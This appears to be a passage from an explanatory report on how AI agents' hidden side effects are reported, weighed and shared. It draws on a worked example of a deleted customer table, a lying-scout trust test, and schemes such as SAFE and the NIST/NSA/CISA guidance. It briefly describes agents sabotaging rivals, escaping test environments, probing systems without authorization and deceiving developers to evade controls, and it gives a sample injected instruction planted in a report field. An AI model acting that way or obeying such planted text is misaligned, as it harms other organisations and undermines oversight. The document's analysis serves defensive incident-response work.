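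| What changed | A job to remove duplicates deleted 1,000 rows. The table now has no row for 400 customers. |
| When | 2:14 p.m. today. Version 52 and all later versions are affected. |
| Which records | The 400 customer numbers in the attached list |
| How it is known | The numbers are in version 51 and missing from version 52. The database log shows 1,000 deletions by agent A in trace 7f3a. |
| Confidence | Almost certain that the rows are missing. About 95% that the deletions were mistakes, because none of these customers has a recorded cancellation. |
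| What remains unknown | Whether the job changed any of the remaining rows, and whether anyone copied the table after 2:14 p.m. |
| Who may have used the data | Agent B read version 52 at 3:14 p.m. Agents C and D may have used B's forecast. |
| What to do | Stop using version 52 for any task that needs a complete customer list. Hold renewal notices. Do not delete the backup. |
| Next message | An update by 6 p.m., or a cancellation when the table is correct |

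The report separates the observation that the rows are missing from the conclusion that they were deleted by mistake. B can confirm the observation by looking up a few of the customer numbers, even if the conclusion is wrong. If the report gave only an overall confidence of 95%, B could not tell which part was in doubt.

Agent A could not have written most of this, because it had mistaken the 400 customers for duplicates. The database is better placed to list who read the table, but only A can add the matching rule it used. A good report may therefore combine entries from several systems, each labeled with its source.

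Without the field for unknowns, B might assume that everything outside the list of 400 was safe. The program compared only customer numbers, so it would have missed a wrong address in one of the remaining rows.

### Stopping, restoring and recomputing

The missing rows have already affected B's forecast, C's budget and the support hours that D cancelled. The company can repair all this in five steps:

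1. B, C and D stop using version 52 and anything based on it.
2. An operator finds every later result that depended on version 52.
3. The operator restores the 400 rows from version 51.
4. B runs its forecast again and gets $940,000. C then sets a new budget of $94,000.
5. D orders the support hours again.

B must run again before C, or C will read the old forecast and repeat its mistake. The company should restore only the missing rows, because restoring all of version 51 would bring back the 600 duplicates and erase any legitimate changes made since. If it has no record of which results used which version, it must treat everything its agents produced from the table after 2:14 p.m. as suspect. This is safe but could take a lot of work.

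Chan and colleagues call voiding or undoing an agent's action a rollback. They say it requires a mechanism that can reverse the action and a way to request the reversal. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and Chan and colleagues cite software that returns a language model's environment to an earlier saved state. Two parties could also agree in advance to reverse a deal if an independent monitor decides one side's agent manipulated the other's. Unlike a shared reporting format, rollbacks can help a company even if few others adopt them.

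Some actions have no practical rollback. Chan and colleagues give the example of a robot physically harming someone, where compensation may be the only remedy. They also say rollbacks might help with the theft of sensitive information, but this seems optimistic because a company can't make a stranger delete a copied customer list, even if it can cancel a stolen password. In the example, step 5 depends on the supplier, which may have sold the cancelled hours to someone else.

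Easy rollbacks could also make people careless. If someone else will undo an agent's mistakes, its developer has less reason to prevent them and its user has less reason to watch it. Chan and colleagues suggest charging users an insurance premium, or making them pay part of each claim. Rollbacks also create problems for the other party, since a shop cannot plan its stock if customers' agents can reverse orders at unpredictable rates.

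A rollback can have hidden side effects too. Suppose an employee notices that 30 customers are missing and re-enters their details. When the operator later restores all 400 rows, those 30 customers appear twice. The repair therefore needs its own report listing the restored records, and the operator should check the table against that list before cancelling the original warning.

### How much one report should count

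B also has to decide whether the report is true. Suppose that agent A damages the table in 1% of its jobs. A reporting agent detects 90% of the damaged jobs, but it also raises a false alarm on 5% of the undamaged ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability of damage after one report:

$$P(\text{damage} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.15$$

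Out of 10,000 jobs, the agent correctly reports 90 of the 100 damaged ones and wrongly reports 495 of the 9,900 undamaged ones. Only 90 of its 585 reports, or about 15%, are right. The agent is fairly accurate, but false alarms outnumber correct reports because undamaged jobs are so much more common.

A second report makes a large difference if it is independent. Each report is 18 times as likely when there is damage as when there isn't (90% divided by 5%), so it multiplies the odds of damage by 18. The odds start at 1 to 99, rise to 18 to 99 after the first report, and reach 324 to 99 after the second, a probability of about 77%.

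If the second agent repeats the first agent's report, the probability stays at 15%. The copy would have arrived whether or not the first report was true, so it adds no information. Cases in between are common. For example, if there is an even chance that the second agent copied the first instead of checking for itself, and B can't tell which, two reports raise the probability to only about 25%.

Reports should therefore identify their original evidence. ETSI's hazard warnings partly do this, because a forwarded warning keeps its identifier, while two cars that detect the same patch of ice create separate ones. But separate identifiers don't guarantee independent evidence, since two reporters may have read the same faulty log.

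The calculation also applies when no report arrives. Silence from the reporter in the example lowers the probability of damage from 1% to about 0.1%. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents admitted only about a fifth of their incomplete reviews. If a reporter disclosed damage at that rate and had the same 5% false-alarm rate, its silence would lower the probability only to about 0.84%, so B would be wrong to treat that silence as evidence that the table was sound.

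Even a 15% chance that the report is true can justify action. If B expects to lose $40,000 when the report is true, the expected loss is about $6,000. B should then hold the renewals if doing so would prevent the loss and the delay would cost less than $6,000. Overwriting the table from a backup is harder to reverse, so it needs stronger evidence. B can often check the report instead of relying on a probability. Looking up the 400 listed customers takes little time, and the result does not depend on the reporter's honesty or past accuracy.

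### One liar among four scouts

Anthropic has tested whether agents can work out which sources to trust. In each trial, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a situation it could not observe, such as which of two routes to take. Its only information came from four scripted programs called scouts. Each scout reported on part of the situation, for instance the speed of one route, and the parts overlapped. One scout gave false reports at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decision. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable.

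The reports overlapped, so the liar would eventually contradict an honest scout. Anthropic compared the agents with two simple strategies, one that trusted everyone and averaged the reports, and one that ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it. As the liar lied more often in the route-choosing test, Mythos 5 kept making the right decision about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the accuracy of a listener that knew who was lying.

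The test favoured the agents in some ways, since three of the four scouts were honest and the liar did not change its behaviour. Two liars working together could make an honest scout look dishonest by contradicting it, and a liar could tell the truth until an important decision came up. But the agents also had no warning and no history of the scouts' earlier reports, and a real company could supply both.

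Making agents more suspicious would not solve the problem by itself. In Anthropic's hidden-profile test, described earlier, most groups reached the wrong decision when each agent held a different piece of the decisive evidence. If only one agent notices real damage, it may look just like a lone liar. Anthropic suggests that agents need something like the institutions people use, such as reputations, or courts that discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. Reports could also include the sort of evidence that ETSI requires from vehicles, so that the receiver can check a claim without having to decide how far to trust the agent making it.

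### Floods and false accusations

A flood of spurious reports wastes reviewers' time and makes true reports less informative. In the earlier example, the reporter raised false alarms on 5% of undamaged jobs. If an attacker raised that rate to 50%, one report would increase the probability of damage from 1% to only about 1.8%. B could reasonably ignore it, which may be what the attacker wants.

Chan and colleagues suggest that identity binding could reduce the problem. This means confirming the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions, which could be done through an agent ID. The identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only for legal action, or a credential could show only that some real person is responsible for the agent.

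Binding also helps B count independent sources. Creating many false identities to gain influence is called a Sybil attack. If one person used five agents to send the same false report, and B treated the reports as independent, B's estimate of the probability of damage would rise above 99.9%. If B could tell that the five agents had one owner, it could count their reports as one source.

However, a report can be false even when the sender's identity is confirmed. ETSI defines a misbehaving vehicle as one that sends false or misleading messages with valid certificates. Chan and colleagues describe a similar weakness in the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other how to reach different parts of the internet. Any network can claim to have a route, and others cannot verify the claim. In 2008 an internet provider in Pakistan, trying to block YouTube within the country, accidentally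 sent out false routing information and took YouTube down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a verifiable version of the protocol, which is a reason to build checks into a reporting format before it becomes popular.

An agent might also file a false report to harm a rival. The agents that sabotaged each other in Anthropic's translation experiment would have gained from a report persuading everyone to stop using a competitor's program. One safeguard is to separate the warning from the accusation. B needs to know that version 52 is incomplete, but not who damaged it. Evidence against agent A can go to an operator, who can compare it with other reports before restricting A, much as the misbehaviour authority does for vehicles.

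In the Bayes example, about 85% of the reports are wrong even though the reporter is honest, so penalizing every mistaken report would soon stop it from reporting. It would be fairer to ask reporters for a probability with each report and, over many reports, compare those probabilities with how often the reports turn out to be right. An agent that is right about 15% of the time is doing its job well if it gives a probability of 15%, but not if it claims to be certain.

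An attacker can also use a report to attack the system that reads it. Chan and colleagues warn that self-copying prompts, similar to computer worms, could spread through the channels that agents use to communicate. The malicious email in the EchoLeak case worked by hiding instructions in ordinary text. In an incident report, an attacker could easily put such instructions in the "What to do" field, for example "restore the table from this link". Xie and colleagues found that agents are especially likely to accept a false message that looks official. A safer format would offer a short list of permitted actions, such as pausing or checking, and agents would treat any other text in the report as unverified information.

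### The privacy cost of detail

The list of 400 customer numbers makes the report easy to verify, but it is also personal data. Sending it to B reveals little, because B already has access to the customer table. It would be harder to justify sending the list to the company that supplies the support hours, which needs to know only that the order was $4,000 too low and that a correction is coming.

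One solution is to issue a short public notice and keep the details behind access controls. The notice would contain the version number, the number of missing customers and the recommended action. A system with permission could request the full list. Ezell and colleagues recommend a similar division between the report and the material for investigators. They caution that privacy laws and confidentiality agreements may limit what companies can keep or share, even with investigators, and that companies are uncertain about their liability when they document an incident. No secure system yet exists for sharing detailed records of agent incidents between organisations.

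DMARC has the same difficulty. Besides daily summaries, it allows providers to send reports about individual messages, which would be more useful for diagnosing a fault. Many providers don't send them, partly because the reports can reveal who wrote to whom.

Hiding a reporter's identity protects privacy but can make its reports harder to assess. ETSI requires vehicles to sign misbehaviour reports with temporary identities that the authority must not be able to link to a vehicle's long-term identity. This protects drivers, whose reports could otherwise show where they had been. But the authority may find it harder to tell whether two reports came from two cars or from one car that had changed its temporary identity, and it cannot easily track each car's accuracy. A company's own agents have less need for this protection because they have no travel history to protect, so the company can give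 each one a lasting identity and track how often its reports are right.

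## Do schemes for sharing incidents between organisations work?

A company can set up its own agents to warn each other, but it can't require other companies to disclose what their agents did. Pilots, network defenders and now AI developers have tried to solve this problem with shared reporting schemes. Some of these schemes mainly help people learn from past incidents, rather than warn a system that is about to use damaged data.

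### Why a company may stay silent

Suppose ten other companies run agents with the same loose matching rule that led agent A to delete 400 live customers. If the first company tells them what went wrong, each avoids a $20,000 loss, but the first company spends $50,000 on legal advice and lost business. The eleven companies together would be $150,000 better off, but the only one that knows about the problem gains nothing by sharing it. An agreement to share incidents would help all of them over time, but each would do better still by reading the others' reports and withholding its own.

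A company that has broken a rule also has to worry about being fined. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell addressed this in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). If the authorities catch a hidden violation with probability $p$ and fine the company $F$, staying silent costs it $p \cdot F$ on average. Kaplow and Shavell proposed a fine slightly below that amount for violators who report themselves.

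If a company has a 10% chance of being caught and the fine is $1 million, staying silent costs it $100,000 on average. It will therefore report itself if the fine for doing so is $99,000. This lower fine hardly changes deterrence, because a company thinking about breaking the rule still expects to pay about $100,000.

The regulator also saves work. If it inspects a tenth of 1,000 companies, it makes 100 inspections. If 200 of those companies have broken the rule and all of them report it, the regulator needs to inspect only a tenth of the other 800, or 80 companies, and any violator that stays silent still has a 10% chance of being caught. The regulator must carry out those 80 inspections even if it expects to find nothing, because companies report only under the threat of inspection. Robert Innes pointed out in *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (1999) that a violator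 who reports can also start repairing the damage at once. For hidden side effects this may be the largest benefit, because the damage tends to spread until someone reports it.

### Where the argument fails for agents

The fine is often a small part of what disclosure costs. Suppose a company also loses $D$ in lawsuits and departing customers once the public learns of the incident, whether it confessed or was caught. It will report only if the reduced fine $s$ satisfies

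$$s + D < p\,(F + D)$$

With the same $p$ and $F$, and $D$ at $50,000, the right-hand side is $105,000, so the reduced fine must be below $55,000. If $D$ is $200,000, the right-hand side is $120,000, so even a fine of zero isn't low enough, and the regulator would have to pay the company more than $80,000 to report. This is because reporting makes $D$ certain, while silence leaves a 90% chance of avoiding it. A scheme can lower $D$ by keeping reports confidential or by protecting reporters from lawsuits, and a regulator can make silence less attractive by punishing concealment separately.

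The argument also depends on violators knowing what they did. An operator that doesn't know its agent damaged something can't respond to a discount, and it may even have a reason not to find out. Suppose monitoring costs $2,000 a year and the chance of a violation is 5% a year. If a violation costs the operator about $100,000 when it monitors and reports, and $100,000 on average when it doesn't monitor, it gains nothing from paying for monitoring. To make monitoring worthwhile, the fine for reporters would have to fall below $60,000, which weakens deterrence. Penalising operators that fail to keep adequate logs would avoid this trade-off, but the regulator would have to decide what counts as adequate.

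Finally, many hidden side effects break no rule. If $F$ is zero, the regulator has no fine to reduce, and the company will report only if reporting costs it very little or it expects something useful in return.

### What aviation did about near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of landing clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but it had no channel for warning other airlines.

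The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, opened a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked the space agency NASA to act as a neutral third party. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it written accounts of unsafe situations. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter for details. They remove names and other identifying information before the account enters a public database.

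FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports for enforcement, unless they concern an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the penalty if the person sent NASA a report within 10 days, the violation was inadvertent, and the person has had no other recorded violation in the previous five years. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the fine for reporters is zero and confidentiality makes $D$ small. The conditions preserve some deterrence, since a pilot who breaks rules deliberately or repeatedly gets no waiver.

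NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received around 100,000 reports a year in recent years and more than two million altogether. NASA warns that the total can't show how often any kind of incident happens. People choose what to report, nobody verifies most of the accounts, and some reporters are probably more interested in the waiver of penalties than in safety. If 300 people report confusion at one airport, there were probably many cases, but a rise to 400 the next year might only mean that more people chose to report it.

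It is also hard to say how many accidents the reports have prevented. US airline accidents became much rarer after the 1970s, but ground-proximity alarms spread through the fleet at about the time NASA's system began, and training and radar improved too. The system's record is good evidence that protecting people who file reports encourages reporting, but the evidence that those reports save lives is mostly individual cases in which someone fixed a reported hazard.

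Analysts screen reports within a few working days, and NASA alerts the FAA or another responsible body if a hazard persists. That is fast enough for lasting hazards such as a misleading chart or a badly marked runway, but an aircraft heading for a mountain needs a cockpit alarm. A deleted customer row falls between these cases, because it may still be missing next week, but agent B will already have sent out the renewals.

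### Cyber threats at machine speed

The US government has also tried automatic sharing. In 2016 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, set up Automated Indicator Sharing. Companies and government bodies exchange indicators, such as the internet address of a server that attackers use, in a format that software can read and act on. Participation is voluntary and free, and a 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits over what they share. In principle, one organisation's discovery could reach another's firewall within minutes.

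The DHS Office of Inspector General has reviewed the service several times. The figures below come from its 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
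| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

In 2021 half the participants left, but the volume of shared indicators fell by only 18%. The next year a tenth of the remaining participants left and the volume fell by 92%, because one of them was a federal body that had supplied about 9 million indicators. The recovery in 2024 was similarly fragile because one security platform, which joined that March, supplied more than 8 million of the year's indicators, while all the other participants together supplied fewer than 2.3 million.

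The inspector general had already raised most of these problems in a 2024 report. According to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*, the inspector general blamed the decline on a lack of outreach. The Record reported that the inspector general also criticised CISA for missing information about the programme's funding. A year later, the inspector general still considered the outreach inadequate. By then CISA put the running cost at about $1 million a month, which works out at roughly $114,000 a year for each participant.

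The amount of information shared was a poor guide to its usefulness. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* described an earlier review of 2019 and 2020, when sharing was growing quickly, which found that the information was not always good enough to identify and counter threats. More recently, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten answered, all of them private organisations. The participants that investigators interviewed called the service useful, but those who found it useless were probably less likely to reply.

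So legal protection and a fast channel weren't enough to keep organisations contributing. The protection is also insecure, since the 2015 law lapsed at the end of September 2025 and Congress revived it only temporarily that November. Shortly before the lapse, the inspector general found that CISA had not finalised a plan for the service without the law, though CISA said it had no near-term plan to close the service.

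Copying this design for AI agents raises another difficulty. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that agent failures often leave "no signature to match and no fix to deploy". That description fits an agent's tendency to exceed instructions, but it applies less to what the agent leaves behind. Every company can block a malicious software package by name, and the issuer of a stolen credential can cancel it. A damaged customer table also has an exact version number, but that number is useful only to the few systems that read the table.

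### The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange

In October 2024 the non-profit MITRE and more than 15 companies started a scheme for sharing AI incidents, in which anyone could submit an incident and members received anonymised data, according to Dark Reading's *MITRE Launches AI Incident Sharing Initiative*. The most detailed current proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which followed the attack on Hugging Face. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that Nvidia launched in July 2026, published a draft on 4 August. Contributors at Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the first version, according to Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, hosts the draft as a request for comments, so the rules may still change.

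SAFE would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for controls that fail repeatedly, and publish guidance, tests and detection rules. Its founders want it to focus on learning and leave blame and enforcement to others. They also want independent governance, so that no single vendor controls its findings.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* gives the main duties. Members would report an incident if an AI system

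- accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorization
- breaches confidential information
- continues to probe a live target after its operator suspects that this is unauthorized.

Some near misses would also count. Members would have to report an incident even if the agent's belief that it was in a simulation might explain it. They would also have to preserve the agent's prompts, traces, tool calls and permissions. They would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days.

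Of these steps, only the notice to affected organisations could stop damage in progress. The attack on Hugging Face itself lasted less time than SAFE allows for a first report. The later steps could still help other companies check whether their agents can escape the same way. The draft mainly covers security breaches. Agent A had permission to delete rows from its own company's table, so its mistake probably wouldn't be reportable, even if an outside supplier later acted on the wrong forecast.

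Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that SAFE was modelled on NASA's system, and compared the software around an agent to a flight recorder. NASA's system collects written accounts from people it promises to protect, but flight recorders go to accident investigators, who have legal powers to collect evidence. SAFE would ask companies to volunteer recorder-like evidence without formal legal protection. In the earlier arithmetic, SAFE's confidentiality would reduce $D$, but a company would still have to worry about a customer's lawyers demanding the report.

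Another Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But the companies most likely to have something to report are largely absent. In October, Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not on the alliance's list of more than 100 members. When a questioner doubted that rivals would share, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy conceded that companies would ask whether sharing was in their interest, but said that hundreds more were waiting to join. A long list of members is weak evidence of sharing, as Automated Indicator Sharing showed. The large developers have agreed to exchange information about threats and weaknesses through their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. A company outside the forum gets a warning only if a member decides to send one.

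### The October 2026 practices

In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, all US agencies, published voluntary guidance for organisations that train and test advanced agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* calls advanced AI "super intelligence", or SI. It defines an SI control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set on the task, or the measures that keep people in control. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

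Under this definition, an incident need not harm anyone. An agent that escapes its test environment and does nothing further has caused a control incident, while under the OECD's definitions from the first section it would be a hazard at most. This helps with early warning, because a developer doesn't have to wait until someone is harmed. It is less clear whether the definition covers an honest mistake like agent A's. The limits can be implicit, so one could argue that deleting live customers broke an unstated rule of the task, but a company could just as easily decide that its agent had only done the job badly.

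An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a malicious email had tricked agent A into deleting the same 400 rows, agent B would have had the same wrong table, but the agencies would treat the deletion as instructed. It might still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which companies handle through other channels. A warning would be most useful at the start, but the operator often doesn't know the cause then.

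National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the three of the ten practices that concern reporting. Operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it used only to reach its final target, and should share timelines and transcripts with those parties' investigators. After meeting any legal duties, they should voluntarily send information about control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. They should also inform the public where appropriate, "as early as feasible", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Another practice asks operators to set up a channel for reports from outsiders. That could partly solve the problem of operators not knowing what their agents did. Hugging Face, for example, discovered its break-in before OpenAI made the connection.

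The main objection is that the guidance helps the operator more than the damaged party. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by an executive at the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions that four large developers disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, and none of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time, so none belonged to the guidance's main audience. The article lists delays of 72 days, 84 days and about four months before discovery or notice. Companies typically keep the relevant logs for 90 days, so the victim in the four-month case may have had no logs left to compare with the developer's account.

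His company sells services to such victims. His complaint is somewhat overstated, because the agencies do ask operators to notify victims. But notification is voluntary, so victims can't insist on it, and they need separate guidance on what to do before anyone contacts them. He advises keeping logs for longer, revoking an intruding agent's access, and making it easy for AI developers to find the right person to contact.

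NIST has acknowledged part of the gap. Slides from its May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish continuous information sharing, which is for collective learning, from incident reporting, which formally notifies a government body. A warning to the company whose data is wrong fits neither description very well. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed incident information sharing as an area for future work.

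### Legal duties to report

Several laws now require reports about AI incidents, or soon will. The EU's AI Act has separate duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, and for the most capable general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the largest models. The US federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) covers cyber incidents of any origin. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026) reports that the Act's final rule was still under White House review on 11 November 2026.

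| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days after the provider learns of a serious incident; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
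| California's SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A state office | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | 1 January 2027 |
| US law on critical infrastructure | CISA | Generally 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | Awaiting the final rule |

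The dates in the first row reflect amendments that postponed the high-risk rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The thresholds are high. A serious incident under the AI Act involves death, a breach of fundamental-rights law, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. California's list consists mostly of deaths, injuries and catastrophes. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to get round controls and thereby materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A $40,000 error in a renewal forecast would almost certainly fall below all of these thresholds. If the 400 customers were Europeans, the EU's data protection law might be more relevant, because it counts accidental loss of personal data as a breach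 and normally requires the company to notify the regulator within 72 hours.

Most near misses also fall outside these duties. Every deadline in the table is counted from when someone learns of the incident or decides that one has occurred, so a shorter deadline does not help with a side effect that is still hidden.

A government office that receives an incident report can pass it on as a warning to others. CISA says it uses incident reports to identify attack campaigns and warn potential targets. California's office will instead publish an anonymised summary once a year from 2027. This is useful for lawmakers but far too slow to help a company with a damaged database.

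### How long disclosure takes now

Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, has listed 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), the median time from the agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the incidents had a fully disclosed root cause, and 12% (about seven) had the exact model and version disclosed.

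This count comes from a vendor, which benefits if the problem looks serious. The list also leaves out the worst cases, because an incident nobody disclosed has no delay to measure. An incident from September 2026 that takes 100 days to come out could not yet be on a list dated 30 October, so the recent incidents on the list are only those disclosed quickly. Because of both omissions, the true delay is longer than 70 days.

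However, the 70 days run until public disclosure and include the time it took to discover the incident. Some operators may have privately told the affected companies much earlier. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with SAFE's four business days or New York's 72 hours. To find out whether a deadline helps, researchers would need to know when the damage began in each incident, when the operator learned of it, and when the affected party did. Better counts will also require non-public information. Ezell and colleagues note that existing reporting processes rely largely on public data, which excludes material such as an agent's recorded reasoning.

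### Voluntary or mandatory?

The best argument for voluntary, confidential reporting is that it can collect incidents a law would struggle to define. An agent that tests a boundary and fails has harmed no one, so a statute is unlikely to require a report, but Krell expects these near misses to be the most valuable information. Reporters who fear punishment will have a lawyer write the minimum, whereas protection lets them admit that the instructions were sloppy or that a colleague ignored an alert, which helps others avoid the same mistake. NASA's two million reports are strong evidence that people will write such accounts when they are truly protected.

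A voluntary scheme, however, is least likely to receive reports from those with the most to hide. It can also collapse when one or two contributors leave, as CISA's did. A legal duty applies to rivals equally, so a company that discloses doesn't lose customers to one that stays quiet. With a common definition and a known set of companies, the authorities can begin to count incidents, which NASA cannot do from its reports. They can also punish concealment, and without that threat a reduced fine gives companies little reason to report themselves. Compliance costs money, and Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* raises the objection that only the largest laboratories might manage it. It suggests common templates, shared testing facilities and narrowly scoped disclosure rules as remedies.

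Aviation uses both approaches. US operators must immediately notify accident investigators of crashes and certain serious incidents, while NASA collects reports of near misses in confidence. The same division seems sensible for agents, with a duty to report actual harm to others and protection for people who report near misses. Such a scheme would have to decide who counts as the reporter. NASA protects individual pilots, but SAFE would take reports from companies, so an engineer who noticed a problem would depend on the company to report it.

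Neither approach is fast enough to protect a system like agent B, which read the customer table an hour after A's deletions. A report that goes first to a central office will rarely reach the affected company within an hour. A direct message can, if the operator knows who uses the data. Companies that exchange data regularly could write a duty to notify each other into their contracts, with a named contact and a deadline in minutes or hours. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at NIST's May workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notification. Such terms would work for a supplier of support hours, but a company has no contract with a stranger whose agent breaks into its systems.
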